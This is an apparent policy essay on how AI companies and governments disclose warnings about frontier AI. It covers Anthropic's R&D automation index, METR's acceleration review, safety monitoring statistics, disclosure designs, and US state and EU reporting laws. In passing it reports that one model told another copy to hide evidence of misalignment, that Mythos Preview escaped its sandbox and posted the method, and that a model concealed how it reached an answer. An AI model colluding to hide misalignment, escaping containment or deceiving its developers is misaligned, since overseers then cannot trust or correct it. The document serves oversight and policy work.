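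In September 2026 Anthropic published a more systematic measure, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated its AI research and development on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

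Anthropic admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Another possible problem is that if Claude takes on many small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, its share of the work rises without people doing any less. An outside checker would want human experts to re-rate a sample of the same tasks, and the mix of tasks to stay the same from one report to the next.

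Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also published an update in early September on its efforts to automate research. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, but that goal doesn't measure its progress so far. Until companies adopt a common scale, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic is further along.

### A quarter of the work without twice the speed

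In September, Anthropic had still reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, although its 26% figure sounds like a sign of much faster progress. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5×, according to thezvi. The 26% figure is compatible with the lack of a reported doubling, mainly because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole process can speed up.

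If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the overall speed-up would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35×.

That is too pessimistic, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. Suppose instead that the work it leads goes ten times faster, the 64% or so where it collaborates goes 1.5 times faster, and the remaining 10% doesn't change. The total time falls to 0.026 + 0.427 + 0.1, or 55% of what it was, a speed-up of about 1.8×. If the collaborative work goes twice as fast, the speed-up is about 2.2×. So whether the pace has doubled depends mostly on how much Claude helps with work it doesn't lead, and the index doesn't measure that.

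Slower parts of the process may also hold up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote so much code that human review became the bottleneck. A reader commenting on an essay by Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated how much faster coding could help. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and code is useless without that work, even instant coding can't more than double their useful output. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling assumptions.

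A legislator reading Anthropic's figures in September could reasonably have concluded that AI was quickly taking over the work of AI research, but that nobody had shown that progress had doubled. The legislator should then have asked how fast progress was with unreleased models included.

METR reported on 5 November, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI,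 with a lot of uncertainty.

METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, which could exaggerate the improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. But the figure could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

People disagree about whether this crosses Anthropic's own danger threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as part of the investigation, thought it probably did, in a comment that thezvi quotes. However, the threshold concerns progress that AI itself speeds up. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain, it would produce a speed-up of only about 1.7×. That is below 2×, but the uncertainty is too large for anyone to be sure. Legislators can see that the company is close to its own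 threshold without settling this question.

### Incidents and near misses

Incident records show what a model did outside tests, and can reveal kinds of behaviour that testers had not thought to look for. Most of these records come from the company's own monitoring systems and employees. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that a US company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it.

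The number of incidents a company reports is easy to misread. A company that watches its models closely will find more misconduct than one that barely looks, and will appear more dangerous if it publishes everything. The number also tends to rise as a company uses its models more, even if each model behaves better. Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview got through network restrictions in about 0.01% of training episodes is more useful than a count, because outsiders can compare that rate with the next model's.

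The record should also include near misses. Before METR's evaluation, OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. A list of cases that caused damage might omit such incidents, even though they make monitoring harder to trust. For each incident, an outsider needs to know what the model's instructions were, what it did, how the company found out, and how much similar activity the company had examined. An independent reviewer also needs some of the original logs, because a company can describe the same event as a clever shortcut or an escape.

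### Safeguards and monitoring

Evidence about safeguards shows what keeps a dangerous capability from causing harm. Anthropic published an unusual amount of it along with the automation index. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month.

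This comes to roughly 21,000 blocked decisions, but the published figures don't include the number of harmful decisions the monitor missed. If every block was justified, the monitor missed about 200 harmful decisions if it catches 99% of them, and about 21,000 if it catches half. To estimate the catch rate, a company can plant known harmful actions among the ordinary ones, without warning the people who run the monitor, and report how many the monitor catches. An outside tester should choose at least some of the planted actions.

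A second system reviews what the agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in every 2,000, go to a person. This may be sensible, since most flags are probably trivial, but the rest depend on automated judgement. An outsider could check that judgement by reading a random sample of the transcripts that never reached a person.

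Anthropic also disclosed that in one week in July, about 6% of its research computing power went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing. One week is also a short sample. The figure would be more useful if the company published it every quarter and kept the same definition of safety work.

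### The company's own assessment

A company's risk report can explain things that no single test could, such as why a model with a dangerous skill would have trouble using it. But the company is evaluating its own work and could lose a great deal if the findings are bad.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case rested on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, Anthropic's framing and the coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research at an earlier stage.

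METR saw more evidence than the public did. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, some results of internal monitoring and an internal review of the report. METR also read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. A reader with only the published report could have spotted gaps in the argument, but could not have checked whether the unpublished evidence filled them.

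In August Anthropic published another risk report. METR compared the public and private versions with other internal data and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This suggests that outsiders shouldn't treat a risk report as up to date a few months after publication, and perhaps not even on the day it comes out. It doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, since the estimate rises when newer models are included and the company invited METR to investigate.

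Outside review only partly solves the problem of companies grading themselves, because the company controls what reviewers may publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its November report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on such an arrangement for formal oversight.

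Outsiders can still learn something from a redacted review if the reviewer explains how much access it had, where the company removed material and which conclusions depend on what is missing. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to explain this. It also helps if a company sets its danger thresholds before it sees the results, because it may otherwise be tempted to set them just above the latest model.

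### Forecasts

Forecasts may be the most useful evidence for legislators, who need to prepare for models that don't exist yet. Companies are well placed to make these forecasts because they know how much computing power they have ordered and which research has recently worked. The data Anthropic gave METR included its predictions of how a future model would score.

Anthropic also has reasons to slant what it says. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report appeared. Rapid progress might impress investors but alarm regulators, so it is hard to guess whether the company would be more likely to overstate or understate it. Independent forecasters can be wrong too. thezvi recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15–1.3× in 2026.

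A short trend can support almost any forecast. Claude led about 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% around February 2028. If it keeps multiplying by 26 every six months, it will reach 100% in mid-November 2026. Both projections fit the two published figures exactly. The second is absurd, and the first could easily be wrong too, because the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

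METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and was not confident. Outsiders can judge a forecaster by its record. If a company deposited a dated forecast before it finished training each model, with a range and the reasons for it, anyone with access could later compare the forecast with the result. After several models, legislators would know how far to trust the company's next forecast.

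### Three proposals for disclosure

Kokotajlo and Ball disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, but agreed on four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, though not how it had achieved it. The company could remain anonymous if the federal government's AI Safety Institute helped to announce the capability. It would also publish the goals and principles it was training its models to follow. It would publish its safety cases for comment, with sensitive details removed, but a regulator would not have to approve them. The law would protect employees who reported violations or extreme risks.

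*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2026, offers a more detailed template. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would argue that this use is safe and describe the safeguards and the remaining risks. They designed the template so that one report would satisfy the rules of California, New York and the European Union. Most of the indicators could appear in a public summary, but those about insiders misusing a model would go mainly to regulators.

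In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI had sketched such a system in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Under the August plan, companies would file confidential reports with the federal government every quarter and whenever something important changed. The government would publish an annual report that combined information from all the companies.

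| Proposal | When a report is due | Main evidence | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo in TIME | When the company first observes a major new capability | Capabilities, training goals, safety cases | The public |
| IAPS template | When a more capable or riskier model enters internal use | Safeguards and remaining risks | Regulators, with a public summary |
| ARI's August plan | Every quarter and after important changes | AI's role in AI research | The federal government |

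Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal is the simplest and would probably inform the public fastest, but it lets the company define a major capability in its own safety plan. It also suits sudden discoveries better than gradual change. Claude's share of Anthropic's research could rise from 1% to 26% without the company having something to announce on any particular day. ARI's quarterly filings would record that change, but the public would see only a combined figure once a year. IAPS's template would give the fullest account of a particular model, and would have required an account of Mythos Preview when internal use began, six weeks before the system card.

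A sensible system could combine IAPS's reports on each new model with ARI's filings on what happens between models, and add a short public notice when either contains something serious. Ball and Kokotajlo's four measures don't include forecasts, so legislators would need to ask for those separately.

### A specimen warning

Most legislators won't read a 100-page evaluation, and a short notice doesn't need to explain how every test works. The sample notice below uses METR's findings and is dated 6 November 2026, the day after METR published them. Its recommendations are illustrative.

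- Finding: Anthropic's AI models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The use of AI to build AI is probably the main reason.
- Confidence: High that progress has sped up, low about the exact amount. The true figure could be as little as 1.3 times the old pace or as much as 3 times. METR saw the company's internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report, so other experts can't fully check it.
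- Comparison: In September, Anthropic's published estimate was at least 1.5 times. In the past year its models improved by about as much as they would previously have improved in two.
- Consequence: If this continues, a law that takes a year to pass will have to deal with models about two years ahead of today's by the old standard. The finding doesn't show that any current model is about to cause a disaster. It is a reason to start work now on rules that would take effect if progress speeds up further.
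- Next check: Anthropic has promised its own analysis within weeks, including whether it has crossed its danger threshold. The committee should ask to read METR's full report in confidence, and should ask for a new estimate within three months that includes every unreleased model. If the new figure is below 1.5, the committee can downgrade this warning. If it is above 2.5, the committee should hold a hearing within two weeks.

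## Who should be told what, and can telling them do harm?

The sample notice above could go to anyone, because knowing that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast doesn't help an attacker. A list of unfixed flaws in a web browser would, so hardly anyone except the browser's makers, who need it at once, should have it until they have fixed the flaws. A company with a worrying finding can publish it, report it to the government in confidence, share it with other AI companies, or tell only those who can defend against the threat.

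Publishing a warning reaches everyone who might act on it and lets outsiders check the claim, but it also informs attackers and rivals. A confidential report to the government can contain far more detail, but is useful only if officials understand it and act on it. Other AI companies, if told, can look for the same problem in their own models, though they may be reluctant to help a competitor. Telling only the defenders, such as browser makers, gets flaws fixed with the least risk, but they have no say in whether the AI company should keep developing the model.

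### Three designs

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides information by who can safely have it. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds its models, such as its data, hardware, training methods and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about safeguards and risks, including test results, near misses and dangerous capabilities. A rival might therefore learn that a model can write working malware, but not how the company trained it.

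Rivals would receive reports only if they also submitted their own, which gives companies a reason to join. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. They admit that the categories overlap. For example, a better way of making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more useful, so it is unclear whether rivals should get it. The public is not among the recipients, so journalists and voters would learn only what a company or government chose to pass on.

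Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, is more open to publication. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they assess risks, unless publishing would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still share what they held back with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield lists eight things a company could disclose before it starts training a model:

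- when training will begin and end
- how much computing power it will use
- what is in the training data
- what capabilities and risks the company expects
- how it will monitor the model during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them
- how it will protect them and the model
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Regulators can check some of these items against others. They can roughly predict what a model will be able to do from its training time, computing power and amount of data together. If a company plans an enormous training run but says it expects no new capabilities, a regulator can ask why before the model exists. The early notice also gives outside testers time to prepare.

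Belfield thinks companies could name their testers publicly but should give full security details only to governments. On five of the eight items, he says little more than that the commercial cost must be weighed against the benefit to society. He recommends consulting companies, researchers and civil society, but doesn't say who decides when they disagree. If the company decides, it will probably keep most of those five items private.

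The third design comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted this practice after interviewing 66 experts. Anyone who finds a dangerous capability, whether a company, contractor, independent researcher or government tester, reports it to a coordinator. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies or firms that make DNA to order. A policy memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, proposes the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, as the coordinator.

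O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security. Government agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them fixed. A year later an adversary builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

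The scheme depends on that year. Defenders get a head start only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either already has models with similar hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. The head start could therefore be most of a year or nothing.

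The United States adopted part of this approach in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. Companies take part voluntarily, and the clearinghouse deals only with cybersecurity. According to an article in War on the Rocks, government and industry have no established channels for sharing information about biological risks.

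Coordinated disclosure is also a poor fit for a model that deceives its overseers, because no federal agency is clearly responsible for handling one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if a model escapes human control, its developer may be the most important defender. The company would then be reporting a problem that only it could fix. The government could check that the company fixed it, but a period of secrecy would protect few outside defenders.

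In 2024 companies were unsure whether sharing test results with each other would break antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from colluding. Belfield argues that they can avoid the problem by publishing the information or sending it through the government.

### Would rivals race harder?

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity. He expected it to start an intense race, which would be won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. In his essay for AI Futures Project, he says he changed his mind because the race is largely happening anyway. If rivals are already going about as fast as they can, announcing a milestone won't speed them up much. He thinks a serious slowdown would require an international agreement.

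He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the USSR. This is broadly right, although the War Department briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944. By then Soviet spies were already passing on technical details of the bomb. If AI follows the same pattern, secrecy will hide the companies' work from voters but not from the Chinese government.

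The comparison is less useful for domestic rivals. Other American AI companies and most developers of open-source models probably can't spy on a company as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so they might learn something new from an announcement. It could show them which line of research works and help them raise money to pursue it. If the company also gave outsiders access to its model, a rival could train its own model on that model's answers (distillation).

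How much harm disclosure would do by speeding up rivals depends on how much time it saves them and on how the leading company would have used its lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and disclosure saves its nearest rival one month. If the leader had planned to spend its whole lead on safety work, it now has five months for that work instead of six. It loses no time for safety work if it had not planned to use any of the lead that way, though the whole field may move a little faster.

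People in the industry and their investors often have a fair idea of what competitors are doing, while the public can dismiss the same rumours as hype. The racing objection is therefore a good reason to keep research methods private, but a fairly weak one for hiding that a danger exists. Kokotajlo now takes a similar position. The disclosures he proposes would leave out model weights to keep them from terrorists.

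### Attackers and copyists

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made an early argument for secrecy about methods in an email that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. His argument is about publishing the science, but a warning can leave that out. For example, someone can report that a model can break into a browser without revealing how to train such a model.

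Even so, attackers who hear about such a model may try to steal it or look for the same ability in models they already have. Secrecy can also do harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that researchers with no trusted channel may post a finding online, which alerts everyone at once. Others may tell nobody because they fear prosecution. For example, someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets could be breaking the Atomic Energy Act.

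Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and Kolt and colleagues point out that even the intended recipients might misuse a report. Kokotajlo's proposal to give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to internal models carries more of this risk than any of the three designs. A company could limit each researcher's use of the models and have people read perhaps one in every thousand transcripts. These safeguards would work less well if researchers needed a version that doesn't refuse requests, because legitimate safety research with it can look just like an attack.

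Kokotajlo accepts that his proposals would let some bad actors learn some things sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this harm, since the main foreign adversaries will already know much of the information. That argument is reasonable for governments with good spies but doesn't apply to criminal gangs, so details of unfixed flaws should go only to the people fixing them.

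### Too many alarms

A company that fears punishment for staying silent may report everything. O'Brien and colleagues expect vague definitions of dangerous capabilities to cause over-reporting, and cite the problems of the CyberTipline, a US service that collects reports of child sexual abuse material.

Suppose a coordinator receives 400 reports a year, four of which describe a serious danger, and has enough staff to investigate 40. If the staff choose reports at random, they will find a serious one about once every two and a half years. But if a quick check can discard nine in ten of the trivial reports without losing a serious one, about 44 will be left, and the staff will find nearly all four. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how sorting can make a large volume of reports manageable. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies, agencies and testers develop a common language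 for sorting reports.

Voters and most legislators have nobody to sort warnings for them. If nothing happens after five alarming announcements, they will probably pay less attention to the sixth, even if it is right. The Oman Observer opinion piece *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that institutions keep discounting evidence because acting before danger is certain seems costly or alarmist. Public warnings should therefore be rare, so that people keep paying attention, and specific, so that they are harder to discount. It also helps if a warning includes the result that would cancel it, so that people can tell a false alarm from a danger that somebody averted.

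### Warnings that help the company

A company that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Government reviews can have the same effect. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a company could tell customers its model had successfully completed a 30-day security review.

A warning can be true even if it is also good marketing. The best test is whether someone with no stake in the company can reproduce the finding. Leaving out the company's name would also help, because the company couldn't then use the report to advertise itself. Kolt and colleagues propose this for some reports, to protect the companies' reputations, though readers might guess the company from the tests it ran.

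Reporting rules might also favour large companies, which can more easily afford the paperwork. Belfield replies that a company planning a frontier training run already has the information, and that writing it down costs little compared with the training. This is convincing for rules that cover only the largest developers, but would be less so if they were extended to small companies and universities.

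Early access to warnings may be a bigger advantage than lighter paperwork. De Mooy wrote in August 2026 that roughly 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models in the United States, and that the government had not published how it chose them. A large bank on such a list could repair its systems before a smaller competitor knew anything was wrong. Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, wants public rules on who is eligible for early access, and points out that these needn't reveal technical details.

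### When the government steps in

Companies have some reason to fear what officials will do with a warning. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy.

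The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. There is no known earlier use of export controls in this way. The Brennan Center (2026) called the export-control ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

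This is evidence that the government can act abruptly, but not that early warning makes it do so. Fable 5 was already publicly released, so officials didn't need a confidential report to know about it. Belfield argues that surprise itself causes overreaction, because a government that first hears of a powerful model from a company's blog post has to respond in a hurry.

Another worry is military use. Executive Order 14409 makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models have hacking abilities serious enough for special treatment. Companies can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and the order rules out a licensing requirement. But the NSA spies as well as defends, so it may prefer to exploit a flaw rather than have it fixed. A memorandum issued four days later bans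 the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, but that ban doesn't address concerns about lawful military use.

De Mooy proposes limits on the government's discretion. A review would have a maximum length, and the company could release the model when time ran out unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Officials would have to give written reasons, and the company could appeal. These limits would help prevent arbitrary decisions, but they wouldn't address Kokotajlo's fear that a president and a company might work together. If that is the danger, the president's officials shouldn't be the only people warned.

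### What if only officials know?

The recipient of a confidential report may misunderstand or ignore it, and then nobody outside can object. In June 2026, Trump administration officials directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, to pause its public reports. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this, citing unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. De Mooy wrote that by August the White House was saying it would also keep its framework for reviewing models secret.

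Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials on 26 June. He argued that CAISI's research helps American developers of models and benchmarks (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports and criticised CAISI for not publishing its findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content. Both men relied on press reports to learn what the government had told its testers to do.

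Other safety reviews let outsiders check more. Drug approvals, vehicle safety rules and environmental permits involve some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Export controls on encryption are a closer comparison, since new medicines are rarely weapons. De Mooy says the government published the key length at which those controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. She thinks it could do the same for AI by publishing the capabilities that trigger a model's review, along with yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

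Such figures would show that officials were acting, but not whether they were right. Someone independent needs to see the evidence to judge that. Kolt and colleagues would give outside experts the same safety information as participating companies and have them advise the government. But if those experts could never speak publicly, officials could ignore them without consequence. The experts should at least be free to announce that they disagree with an official assessment, without revealing secret details.

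### One finding, five recipients

Suppose a company discovers that an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. The table combines parts of the three designs to illustrate one way the company could divide up what it knows. Nobody has adopted this arrangement. Day 0 is the day the company confirms the finding.

| Recipient | What it gets | When | What is withheld |
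|---|---|---|---|
| Government coordinator | Test results, transcripts, safeguards, and a list of who has access to the model | By day 3 | The model's weights and most training methods |
| Makers of the affected software | Full details of the flaws in their own products | As soon as someone has verified each flaw | Flaws in other products, and how the model works |
| Other frontier AI companies | The type of capability, how to test for it, and which safeguards worked | By day 14 | Specific flaws, attack code, training methods and, if possible, the company's name |
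| Independent academics and a legislative committee, in confidence | The test design, edited transcripts and the coordinator's assessment | By day 14 | Unfixed flaws, attack code and training methods |
| The public and the press | A short notice of the capability, how serious and certain it is, and what is being done | On day 30, or earlier if the model leaks or is about to be released | Unfixed flaws, attack code and training methods |

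The academics and the committee would have at least 16 days to examine the evidence before a notice on day 30, so they could object if it was misleading. The software makers would get the most sensitive details, but each would see only the flaws in its own products, so a thief who broke into one of them would not get the whole list of flaws.

The public notice would tell attackers that the capability exists, and defenders might reasonably want more than a month before attackers learn this. But news of Mythos Preview leaked 30 days into internal use, so a plan that depends on much longer secrecy could easily fail. The coordinator could be allowed to postpone the notice once, if it gave the committee written reasons. Without a limit on extensions, officials could keep the finding secret indefinitely. The company would publish each flaw after the software's maker had fixed it. If the model found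 hundreds of flaws at once, fixing and publishing them all could take many months.

The timetable would be different for other findings. If a model had escaped from a sandbox and posted its method online, as Mythos Preview did, the company could tell everyone within days, because only the company would have much to repair and attackers would learn little from the news. If the finding were a biological capability, the company could still notify the public on day 30, but it might have to keep the technical details secret permanently. A software flaw is mostly harmless once it is patched, but there may be no equivalent fix for a new pathogen.

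## What must companies report by law?

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI and the European Union has its AI Act, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. The state and EU laws make companies report certain accidents within days. Their reporting requirements are much weaker when a company discovers a dangerous capability in an unreleased model and nobody has been hurt.

### Three states and the European Union

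California's SB 53 took effect first, in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had agreed changes with the legislature, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois House had voted 110 to 0 for the bill, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as versions of one template.

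All three apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, which can take the form of a system card. It must report critical safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

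The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
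|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California | Companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market; the duties below apply to models with systemic risk |
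| What they report | Safety framework, a report on each released model, critical safety incidents, summaries of internal-use risk | The same, plus a statement of ownership | The same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | That a model has crossed the computing threshold, safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents |
| Which authority receives the confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency; incidents also go to the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
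| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Deadline for a report on a model | By release | By release | By release | Before release |
| Models used only internally | Risk summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule the agency accepts | No clear duty to report on their risks |
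| What becomes public | Framework and model reports, with redactions | The same, plus a list of registered developers | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

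The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. The three states also fine only large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. For the biggest companies, fear of bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fines.

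### What counts as an incident

The states' short deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", and all three laws define that almost identically. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
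- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

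The first three kinds of incident require harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world but hadn't yet hurt anyone with it, SB 53 would not require an incident report. The EU's Code is stricter on this point and requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Its other deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, rights or the environment.

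Only the fourth kind can apply before any harm, and it is narrow. Mythos Preview escaped its sandbox after a simulated user told it to, and it posted the method online, which was reckless rather than deceptive. In another case, the model deceptively hid how it had got an answer, but Anthropic didn't think it had hostile goals and might reasonably have decided that the catastrophic risk was no higher. So SB 53 probably did not require a report on either event, although both were clear warning signs.

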